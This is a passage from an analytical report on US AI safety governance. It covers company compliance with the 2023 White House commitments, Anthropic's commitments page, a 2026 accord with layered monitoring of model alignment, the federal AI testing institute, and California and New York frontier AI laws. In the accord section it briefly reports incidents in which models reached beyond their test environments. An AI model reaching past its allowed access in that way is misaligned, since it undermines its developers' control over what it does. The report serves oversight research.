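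The commitments lost the White House's attention. When the Biden administration announced them, it promised to keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities, and Trump's officials had no obvious reason to continue.

### How well companies kept them before the revocation

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to check whether companies kept the commitments. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats, and scored 16 companies on each, making 480 judgements. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own published documents showed that it had done what the text described, and 0 if the researchers found no evidence of this.

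Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 (75.6%), and the whole team then settled the other 117. Two people assigning the same share of ones at random would agree about half the time, so 75.6% is less agreement than it sounds. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the promises. "Protecting children", for example, could mean stopping a model from producing abuse material or monitoring how young children use a chatbot.

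The mean score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
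| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outside reports | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The first row overstates how well the companies did. Half of them made no models that produce sound or images, and most of those got full marks for watermarking because they had nothing to watermark. Without the four watermarking indicators, the overall mean falls from 53% to about 47%.

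The last row has two figures for the security of model weights because the paper reports 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results section. The figures differ because Palantir has a score of 0% in one part of the paper and 100% in another. The overall mean is about 53% either way, and at least ten of the 16 companies showed no evidence of protecting their weights.

The ten companies that scored zero may still have protected their weights. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it did not disclose what it did. Companies have a good reason to withhold details of their defences, since a detailed account would help a thief. But for each of the three security indicators, at least one company published enough to meet it, which suggests that the others could have disclosed more.

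Two of the information-sharing indicators depended on the federal AI testing institute. All 16 companies earned a point for joining a forum because they belonged to the institute's consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through their testing agreements with the institute. The companies could continue red-teaming without government help, but they could share information with the government only if an official was willing to receive it.

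The scores can't show whether the commitments changed companies' behaviour. Companies in the first round averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the second. Both groups had more than 15 months before evidence collection ended, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business was closer to what the White House asked for. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places. They might have scored as well without signing. To show an effect, researchers would need scores from before July 2023 or a comparison with similar companies that made no promises.

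An earlier check is consistent with the scores. In 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, Heikkilä found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, and less on sharing information, rewarding outside reports and publishing results.

The paper came out in 2025, but its evidence ends on 31 December 2024, twenty days before the revocation. The 53% is therefore a baseline and does not measure how companies behaved under Trump. The researchers released every score with its justification, so another team could score the same 30 indicators on later evidence and compare the results.

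### Anthropic's commitments page

Anthropic's public account of its commitments is the best-documented case of what a signatory did after signing. Swift (2024) reported in *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue* that the company launched a web page in November 2024 with 72 commitments from the previous 16 months. Wang and colleagues recommended the page to other companies because it matched commitments with actions.

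By early March 2025, about six weeks after the revocation, Anthropic had removed its 2023 commitments from its website. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, noticed the removal. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*, the deleted commitments included promises to share information about AI risks and to research bias and discrimination, and Anthropic appeared to have given no notice.

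Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had not changed its policy and was working on a fix. "We continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments," Clark wrote, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). The company also said it would add a section to the page, according to All Global News' *Anthropic Removes Biden AI Policy Commitments*.

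The timing made a political motive plausible, and the new administration wanted less discussion of bias. But a promise to the Biden White House about image-based sexual abuse stayed on the page throughout, and a company trying to erase its dealings with Biden would have removed that too. Anthropic had also renamed the page, so it may have dropped the text by accident while reorganising the page.

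Three later copies show what happened to the practices. The oldest, Anthropic (2024), is dated 19 November 2024 but describes a research project that Anthropic launched in February 2025, so at least some of its text is from after the revocation. The others are Anthropic (2025), dated 28 August, and Anthropic (2026), dated 23 July. In all three, the company describes its practices by subject and ends each passage by listing "related commitments", the pledges it credits for that practice.

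| 2023 commitment | Matching practice in all three copies | Pledges credited in the oldest copy | Added by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Tests by staff and outsiders | G7 code, both Seoul pledges | Trusted Tech Alliance |
| Information sharing | Frontier Model Forum; work with government institutes | G7 code, both Seoul pledges | None |
| Security of model weights | Security controls, with outside assessors | G7 code | Trusted Tech Alliance |
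| Rewards for outside reports | Bug bounties | G7 code | Trusted Tech Alliance |
| Watermarking | Following the technology, since Claude makes no images of people | G7 code, Seoul business pledge | None |
| Public reporting | A published report on each new model family | G7 code, both Seoul pledges | None |
| Research on risks to society | Research on discriminatory outputs, among other subjects | G7 code, Seoul business pledge | None |
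| Society's greatest challenges | Support for research and public-benefit uses | G7 code, Seoul business pledge | None |

All eight promises still had a matching practice in July 2026, including the research on discrimination that critics feared Anthropic had dropped. None of the copies credits any practice to the 2023 commitments. However, the two older copies end with a list of eight pledges that includes the 2023 commitments in fourth place, so the lack of credit doesn't show that Anthropic had disowned them. If that list was the promised fix, it restored the name of the pledge but didn't identify which practices fulfil it.

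Some of the practices changed while these labels stayed the same. In the two older copies, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By July 2026 its thresholds covered only chemical and biological weapons. A second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, now covered radiological and nuclear threats. Anthropic wrote it to comply with California's frontier AI law and other regulation. The first of the 2023 commitments names radiological weapons, and Anthropic still assesses that risk.

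Another change is smaller and harder to interpret. The oldest copy of the page has the heading "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards", which is close to the wording of the third commitment. In July 2026 the heading was "Cybersecurity Safeguards", and the passage below it did not mention insiders. Wang and colleagues had found an insider-risk programme in Anthropic's security standard, and the company may well still run it, but readers can no longer tell from the page.

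### Keeping a practice and changing its source

Anthropic could attribute its practices to other pledges because several contain similar commitments. The 2023 G7 International Code of Conduct has 11 points on subjects such as risk management, transparency reports and the protection of model weights. Companies do not sign it as they signed the White House list. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which concern risk management, accountability and openness to outsiders. Anthropic also cites a separate Seoul AI Business Pledge.

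A company that red-teams each new model before release could present the same tests as keeping its promise to Biden in 2023, keeping its promise in Seoul in 2024, and complying with state law in 2026. This makes the practice more likely to last, since no single government can remove every reason for it. It fits the prediction that work with several reasons behind it persists, because the G7 code and the Seoul pledges both existed on 19 January 2025. This is weak evidence, though, because it comes from one company's description of itself.

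Nine of the 16 companies that made promises to the White House also signed commitments in Seoul in May 2024. The other seven (Adobe, Apple, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI) had fewer other pledges to fall back on. They were also, for the most part, the companies that had shown the least evidence of keeping their White House promises, with an average score of 39% at the end of 2024, against 64% for the nine.

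When a company credits its testing to a different source, readers may also miss that it has dropped a test. The 2023 text asks companies to test for self-replication. A company that stopped doing so but still tested for cyberattacks could truthfully say that it red-teams its models and cite the G7 code. Only someone comparing its tests with the 2023 list would notice the omission, and the White House never appointed anyone to make that comparison. Even in 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had covered all five subjects.

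Outsiders filled some of this gap by watching what companies published. The Midas Project noticed within days that text had disappeared from an Anthropic web page, but it could not have noticed if Anthropic had kept the text and cancelled the research. Watchdogs also have nothing to compare when a company says nothing about its promises, so the companies that publish most are the most likely to be caught changing their minds.

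Formal reporting does not always add an independent check. Anthropic filed a report on the OECD's transparency site, which collects companies' answers about the G7 code. For several questions about risk, its answers refer readers to Anthropic's own commitments page, which attributes the same practices to the G7 code, so the references are circular.

Less evidence is available about the other signatories. Seven besides Anthropic had published some account of their conduct by the time of Wang and colleagues' study, and the researchers rejected parts of those accounts. Meta claimed to have kept its promise on information sharing by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limits, but the promise concerned information beyond what a company makes public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme without specifying that it covered AI systems. People of Color in Tech reports that several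 technology companies, which it does not name, confirmed after Trump's election that their AI commitments had not changed. Such a confirmation is of little use if nobody had established what the company was doing before.

### The 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed a new set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

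1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and companies also ensure that models do not hack into other systems or gain access to them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
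3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The clause on hacking had a recent cause. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

The accord had no dates, but in early December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors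 have no deadline for finishing their work.

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies in three rounds | Six companies |
| Main risks | Weapons, cyberattacks, use of tools, self-replication, bias | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; alignment; unintended hacking |
| Outsiders' part | Experts help with red-teaming | An auditor assesses the company's controls |
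| Who receives the findings | The public, in reports on major new models | A committee of the company's board |
| Deadlines | None | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| Relation to law | The promises last until similar regulation is in force | Legislation may eventually make sense, but the companies commit regardless |

Of the six companies, all but xAI had also signed in 2023. Eleven of the earlier signatories, including Microsoft and Amazon, did not sign the accord. The five that returned averaged 71% on Wang and colleagues' indicators, compared with 53% for all the 2023 signatories. If the accord's signatories were scored next year and did better than the 2023 group, much of the difference could come from which companies signed.

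The topics changed with the administration. Bias, discrimination, privacy, watermarks and climate change are all in the 2023 text but not in Mascellino's account of the four layers. Biological and cyber risks are in both. The accord also focuses more on the company than on the model. In 2023 the White House mostly asked companies to test, protect and describe their models, whereas the accord covers who inside the company is responsible for the tests and who checks that person's work.

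Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suit the companies making them, and let the public verify the results. The accord sets dated tasks and applies to a narrower group of companies than its predecessor did. A contracted auditor can also see evidence that was unavailable to researchers reading web pages. For example, an auditor could determine whether a company protects its model weights, which public evidence could not settle in 2024, without revealing the defences to a thief. But the auditor reports to the board, and the published terms don't require companies to release even a summary. The public could therefore end up knowing less than it did under the 2023 promise to publish test results.

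A further difficulty is that each company must hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the controls the auditor will assess. A financial auditor checks accounts against rules that somebody else wrote, but here the company writes the standards, chooses the auditor and receives the report. An auditor could therefore find that every control meets the company's standard even if that standard is poor. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish common standards, which might help, but the audited companies would still be writing the rules. In Kruck's terms, the regulator has added an intermediary, but it is appointed by the target, as the rating agencies were.

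Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would police each other, according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Rivals have some reason to expose one another's lapses, since a disaster at one company could bring regulation on all of them, but fear of regulation also gives them a reason to keep quiet. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms less generously as "police yourselves".

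The accord creates no regulatory requirements, so it does not meet the condition for ending the 2023 commitments. On paper, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI now have voluntary commitments to both Biden and Trump. A company that hired its auditor on time but stopped publishing anything about bias would be complying with the accord while breaking its 2023 commitments. The White House has set deadlines only for the accord.

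## The federal AI testing institute under two administrations

Under the 2026 accord, each company chooses the auditor who checks its safety controls. The government also has its own testers, in a small Commerce Department unit that has had three names. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute (AISI), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It survived the revocation even though it depends on the government for its staff, money and leadership. It is harder to tell whether it is still the same institution, partly because it has stopped publishing its results.

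### Three names, one legal basis

Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the institute on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the 2023 order, but the order does not name the institute. Section 4.1 gave the main tasks on testing and guidance to the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST, and the department set up the institute within NIST to do much of that work. The power to hire scientists, test software and publish voluntary guidance came from laws that Congress had already passed for NIST.

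When Trump revoked the order, the institute lost a list of assignments but kept its legal basis, which was the Commerce Department's general powers. A unit that relies on such powers can outlast any one executive order, but the head of the department can also rename it or give it a new mission without asking Congress. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did this in June 2025, when he turned AISI into CAISI with a public statement.

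The third name followed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", of 29 September 2026. Agencies are still adopting the order's new vocabulary. NASA, for example, is updating its communications to match, according to *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a page the agency revised in November 2026.

### What developers agreed to

The institute cannot require developers to share their models, so its work depends on agreements with them. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024. Each agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release, and to work with it on research into risks and ways to reduce them. NIST presented the tests as building on the 2023 order and on the companies' commitments to the White House. But the agreements were between the institute and each company, and revoking the order did not cancel them.

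By May 2026 the institute's earlier partnerships had a new justification. On the 5th it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, these built on the earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, describes the renegotiation as a change to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Anthropic similarly kept its practices but, on its commitments page, credited them to different pledges.

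NIST has made some of the working arrangements public:

- The institute tests models before release, assesses them afterwards, and does joint research with developers.
- Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards.
- Experts from other agencies may take part, through a task force on national security called TRAINS.
- The agreements allow for testing in classified environments.

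The second arrangement matters most for the quality of the tests. If a tester asks an ordinary chatbot how to culture a dangerous pathogen, it will probably refuse. The refusal shows that the safeguard worked on that occasion, but not whether the model contains the answer, which someone could extract by stealing the weights or getting round the safeguard. Testing a version that doesn't refuse measures this directly. Outside researchers rarely get such versions, which makes the institute hard to replace.

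The announcement omits most of what an outsider would need to judge the arrangement. It does not specify which models were tested, how long testers get access before a release, or which terms changed in the renegotiation. It also does not specify whether the institute may publish a result against a developer's wishes, or what happens if a model does badly. Because the agreements are voluntary, a developer that disliked a finding could presumably withhold its next model from testing.

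The institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. That total covers both administrations, so it can't show whether the pace rose after the revocation.

Lutnick also designated the institute as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing, joint research and best practices. This spares companies from having to deal with several agencies, but the same small staff must both tell developers when their models are dangerous and keep them willing to cooperate.

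### What changed in the work

The comparison below runs from the institute's founding to November 2026.

| | AISI, to January 2025 | CAISI and CAISSI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Standards for the safety, security and testing of AI, and for authenticating AI-generated content | Voluntary testing, joint research and best practices with industry, with a focus on national security |
| Risk areas | Biological and cyber capabilities in its published model tests; synthetic content and discrimination in wider work | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; foreign models |
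| Published evaluations | Joint tests with its British counterpart of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, in late 2024 | Reports that included one on the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025; publication had stopped by August 2026 |
| Guidance drafts | Managing the misuse of foundation models, in July 2024 and January 2025 | Automated benchmark tests of language models, in January 2026 |
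| Members' consortium | More than 200 organisations at its launch in February 2024 | Revised terms for members, which dropped safety and fairness, already in use by March 2025 |

The clearest evidence that the institute dropped its work on discriminatory bias is a change in its consortium's cooperation agreement. Will Knight reported in *Wired* in March 2025 that NIST had sent members a new version. The old agreement had encouraged them to help find and correct discriminatory behaviour in models. The new one no longer listed AI safety, responsible AI and fairness as goals, omitted work on labelling synthetic content, and prioritised reducing "ideological bias".

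This ended less testing than it might appear. The two joint reports of late 2024 covered biology, cyberattacks and software development, and the first also examined how well safeguards held up. Neither measured whether a model treated women or ethnic minorities worse. The institute's plans and its consortium's terms included bias, but the reports already read like the work of a security laboratory. Elsewhere in NIST, the ARIA programme continued to cover harmful bias.

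The institute expanded its national-security work from there. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the agreements focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In his June 2025 statement, Lutnick had assigned the institute unclassified evaluations, and less than a year later its agreements also provided for classified ones.

The administration still wanted to know whether a model would mislead people about politics, at least when the developer was Chinese. The Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation from the AI RMF, but it also called for testing Chinese models for misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party. In its DeepSeek report, the institute counted how often the models repeated such narratives.

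Politics in Washington may not fully explain the US institute's narrower mission. In February 2025, four months before Lutnick's statement, Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Britain had a Labour government with no stake in Biden's order. Its ministers may have wanted to please the new US administration, but growing concern about hacking and biological weapons could also have led both institutes to narrow their missions.

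### A testing framework that outsiders cannot read

In June 2026 the institute's work gained a possible new policy basis in section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which covers classified cyber benchmarks and a voluntary 30-day review. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) put three officials in charge of designing the benchmarks and the review framework within 60 days: the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War through the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Secretary of Homeland Security through the cybersecurity agency CISA. The benchmarks include a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA director decides which models do. Through the framework, developers can ask whether a model is covered and help choose the trusted partners who will receive it after the government.

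Like the 2023 order, this one does not name the institute. The three officials must consult the Commerce Secretary through the director of NIST. A May draft had left Commerce out of the consultation, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The draft had also allowed up to 90 days of government access, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14.

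Davis Wright Tremaine expects that assessments under the order may build on the institute's existing tests, and the institute has a role in the framework. But section 3 covers only cyber capabilities. The institute's tests of whether models can help with biological and chemical weapons still rely on the developers' consent, the secretary's directives and the Action Plan, so a future secretary could end those tests even if no order is revoked.

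The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is not, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), which adds that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

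After the White House met with leading technology companies the next day, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that the plan would exempt cheaper models of the kind that developers release openly. Yet smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from the White House's previews, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. A small company might be exempt but have no text to check for the meaning of "lower-cost".

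On 9 September, more than 25 organisations from left and right asked Trump to publish the framework. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they praised the administration's efforts on AI and argued that the government must make the review's rules public. According to Stan, the coalition also thought secrecy would entrench the largest laboratories, because they had seen the rules and their competitors had not. Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026) reports that two Democratic senators then demanded answers about industry's influence on the text.

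The White House had still not released the framework by mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) listed unknowns including which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. Such a ban could affect joint tests like those of 2024. Conner describes the system as de facto licensing, although section 3(c) of the order rules out any mandatory licence. No report of the framework's publication had appeared by early December.

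There is a good argument for keeping part of the testing process secret. If the NSA published its test questions, developers could train models on them, and the scores would stop measuring ability. A public list of the hacking tasks that worry the NSA most could also help attackers. These are reasons to withhold the questions and thresholds, but they do not explain why the government should withhold an unclassified account of who submits a model, who sees the results and how a developer can dispute them.

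People who make crosswalks or benchmarks can't match their items to a text that no outsider has seen. A crosswalk based on section 3 of the order instead would have a few rows about procedure and none about particular tests.

Suppose a small developer finds that its model solves 70 of 100 public exercises in exploiting software. Under the 2023 order, the developer could have compared the model's training compute with the published figure of 10^26 operations, though the definition had other parts too. The threshold in the 2026 order is classified, so a score of 70 could be far above or far below it, and the developer can only ask the government. A benchmark author doesn't have that option and can't truthfully label a test as aligned with the framework.

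Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders would also have no categories to keep if a later president revoked the order. AIR-Bench could keep the 2023 order's categories because that order was public. Officials could also rewrite the unpublished framework at any time, and only the companies that had seen the old version would be able to tell.

### Closer to the White House

Commerce has shared control of the institute with the White House since about April 2026, when Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage it. A senior Commerce official gave this account to The Information, a technology news site, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed it on 12 October. According to the same report, the administration planned to move three senior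 members of the institute to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department as the reason.

In November the Associated Press described a related but less formal arrangement. Two former government officials told its reporter that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), did not name the former officials, who wanted to protect current staff from reprisals. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute. It replied with a statement that neither confirmed nor denied the request and instead covered Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a report on risks that Trump had commissioned from outside advisers, and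 continued American leadership.

The institute was in a poor position to resist such a request. In April it hired a director who lost the job within days. Chris Fall was new in the post when the May agreements were announced, and the announcement quotes Fall on the need for "independent, rigorous measurement science". ABC News reported that by November the replacement director had resigned after a few months and the head of NIST was also acting as head of the institute. The institute's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

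The institute was never legally independent. Under both Biden and Trump, its head answered to a Commerce Secretary whom the president could dismiss. It had some distance from the president because it sat inside an agency with its own scientific customs and a long practice of publishing. If its testers had found a serious biological risk in an American model a week before a launch that the White House had praised, the finding would have gone first to NIST's leadership and the Commerce Department. Under the new arrangement, it might go directly to the president's staff, who are also responsible for promoting American AI.

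The loss of distance would matter less if the institute still published its reports. Readers could compare them with those of the companies and other testers, and notice if the institute's judgements became gentler. But members of Congress were already asking in August why the reports had stopped. With both changes in place, outsiders would have no way to tell whether interference had occurred.

Some people welcome the move, and the Associated Press reported the view that working closer to Trump could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. A warning is of little use if it reaches the officials who can act on it only after the model is on sale. Executive Order 14409 also requires the lead agencies to consult Kratsios and Cairncross, among others, so reporting to them could give the institute a bigger part in the new framework than the order itself does.

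### What survived

The best argument that the institute has lasted is its access to developers' models. Two developers had agreed to pre-release testing in August 2024, and five had by May 2026. The testing methods have also continued, as testers still examine biological and cyber capabilities and work with the TRAINS task force, which the Biden administration set up in November 2024 and its successor kept under the same name. The Trump administration opposed Biden's AI policy and could easily have closed the institute, but it signed more agreements instead. On this view, the institute's change of aims does not mean it has ended, because a public laboratory should take its priorities from the elected government.

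Staff continuity is the weakest part of that case. The Associated Press reports that staff have left, and repeated changes of director make it hard to keep judgement and working relationships from one administration to the next.

The opposing view is that the institute stopped testing safety for the public's benefit and became a security service for the government and its suppliers. The new terms removed fairness, the NSA decides which models the June order covers, and nobody outside can check the institute's work. A secret score can still lead a developer to fix a model, but it can't help a hospital choose between two models or let a state regulator or an academic find a mistake in the test.

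Both accounts are partly right, because the institute's testing had support that its public reporting lacked. Developers wanted expert testers with access to classified knowledge, and security officials in both administrations wanted to know what new models could do. Those interests were enough to keep the testing going. Neither order required the institute to publish its results, and the known terms of the agreements don't either. The institute had published out of habit, so its leaders broke no known rule when they stopped.

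This mostly fits the prediction that a body dependent on the state takes on a new government's aims. The list of subjects is weaker evidence, because Britain's similar change of mission suggests a general trend in AI, but the closer reporting line is harder to attribute to such a trend. The end of publication is more ambiguous, because some findings may have become too dangerous to release as models became more capable, though that would not justify withholding every summary. A published report that criticised an American developer just before an important launch would be good evidence that the institute still had some independence.

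## Statutes, state laws and international standards as anchors

The 2023 order published its compute threshold, and legislators in California and New York have since written it into state law. The threshold in the June 2026 order is classified, so nobody outside the government can copy it. A statute or an international standard is the obvious alternative to an executive order for anyone who wants safety tests to outlast a president, though legislatures have also delayed, rewritten and repealed AI laws in the past two years.

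### The 10^26 threshold from 2023 to 2026

These operations are the additions and multiplications that computers perform while training a model. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training data would need about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 1.02 × 10^26 operations, which is just over the threshold.

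The reporting duty attached to this number had an effect even though its rule was unfinished. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had already sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, according to the proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). The rule would have replaced this survey with quarterly reports on the past quarter and plans for the next six months. A company that no longer met the conditions would have had to keep filing until it had confirmed seven times that nothing had changed.

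Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development of Advanced* (2024) notes that the rule relied on the Defense Production Act, so the department justified it by the needs of the defence industry. Manufacturers were building AI into aircraft, satellites and security software, so the government had to know whether the models were reliable and whether they could easily be attacked or misused.

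Public comments closed on 11 October 2024. The department appears to have neither issued a final rule nor formally withdrawn the proposal. An argument about military strength would have suited the Trump administration, and the new Commerce Secretary could have issued much the same rule under the act, but no executive order now required one.

Before the 2023 order was revoked, California's legislature had already used its compute threshold in SB 1047, a 2024 bill on safety tests that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The legislature used the threshold again in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, eight months after the revocation. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than "10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The 2023 order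 used the same phrase, but SB 53 doesn't cite the order. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has the same definition. In August 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* used SB 53's definition, rather than the order's, to decide which countries have a frontier developer.

Both state laws count computing that a developer adds after the original training run, which the order did not spell out. If a company spends 0.8 × 10^26 operations on the first run and 0.3 × 10^26 on later reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the laws cover the model. The states dropped the order's separate, lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, so a specialised model for designing proteins could fall outside their laws.

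| Text | Threshold | Duty on evaluation | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order | More than 10^26 operations, as an interim figure | Report the results of red-team tests | Revoked |
| Proposed federal rule, 2024 | The same | Report such results every quarter | Never final |
| SB 53 | More than 10^26; the main duties also require revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risks; summarise the results | In force since 1 January 2026 |
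| RAISE Act | The same | Almost the same | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25, which creates a presumption of systemic risk | Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | Duty since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

### What California and New York require

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses. A large frontier developer, one with yearly revenue above $500 million, must also:

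- publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it uses outside assessors, and how it reviews the results before deployment;
- summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk for each new frontier model, with the results and the extent of outsiders' involvement;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

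SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, that carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or that evades human control. These are close to the three examples in section 3(k) of the 2023 order, so California law retains the order's categories as well as its compute threshold. SB 53 does not cover the order's concerns about discrimination and workers.

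SB 53 does not prescribe any test. Suppose a developer's framework says it will ask each new model 100 questions about virology and add safeguards if the model answers 60 correctly. California can't object that 100 questions are too few. But if the developer skips the test, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million, because breaking its own framework is a violation. For a company just above the law's revenue threshold, that is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The developer could also weaken the framework first, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

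Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this arrangement in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that governments know too little about AI risks to write detailed rules but can't safely wait. A law like SB 53 lets companies design their own practices, makes them disclose evidence, and gives officials some power to check it. The report adds that California still needs to strengthen its ecosystem for evaluating models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a conservative US think tank, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Conservative support could help such laws survive a change of government, though a law that regulated the content of tests might not have received it.

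New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act, preserved in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*. It barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to keep records of their tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed those changes on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The changes replaced the original article with one modelled on SB 53 that contains neither provision.

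The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is stronger than California's SB 53 in a few respects. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and repeat violations can cost $3 million each. Large developers must register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay its running costs. The office therefore has steadier funding than the federal testing institute, though it depends on the companies it supervises for that money.

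New York is preparing to enforce the act. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that registration opened on 10 November. A week later, the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A similar law in Illinois, SB 315, starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch.

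### Anthropic's two frameworks

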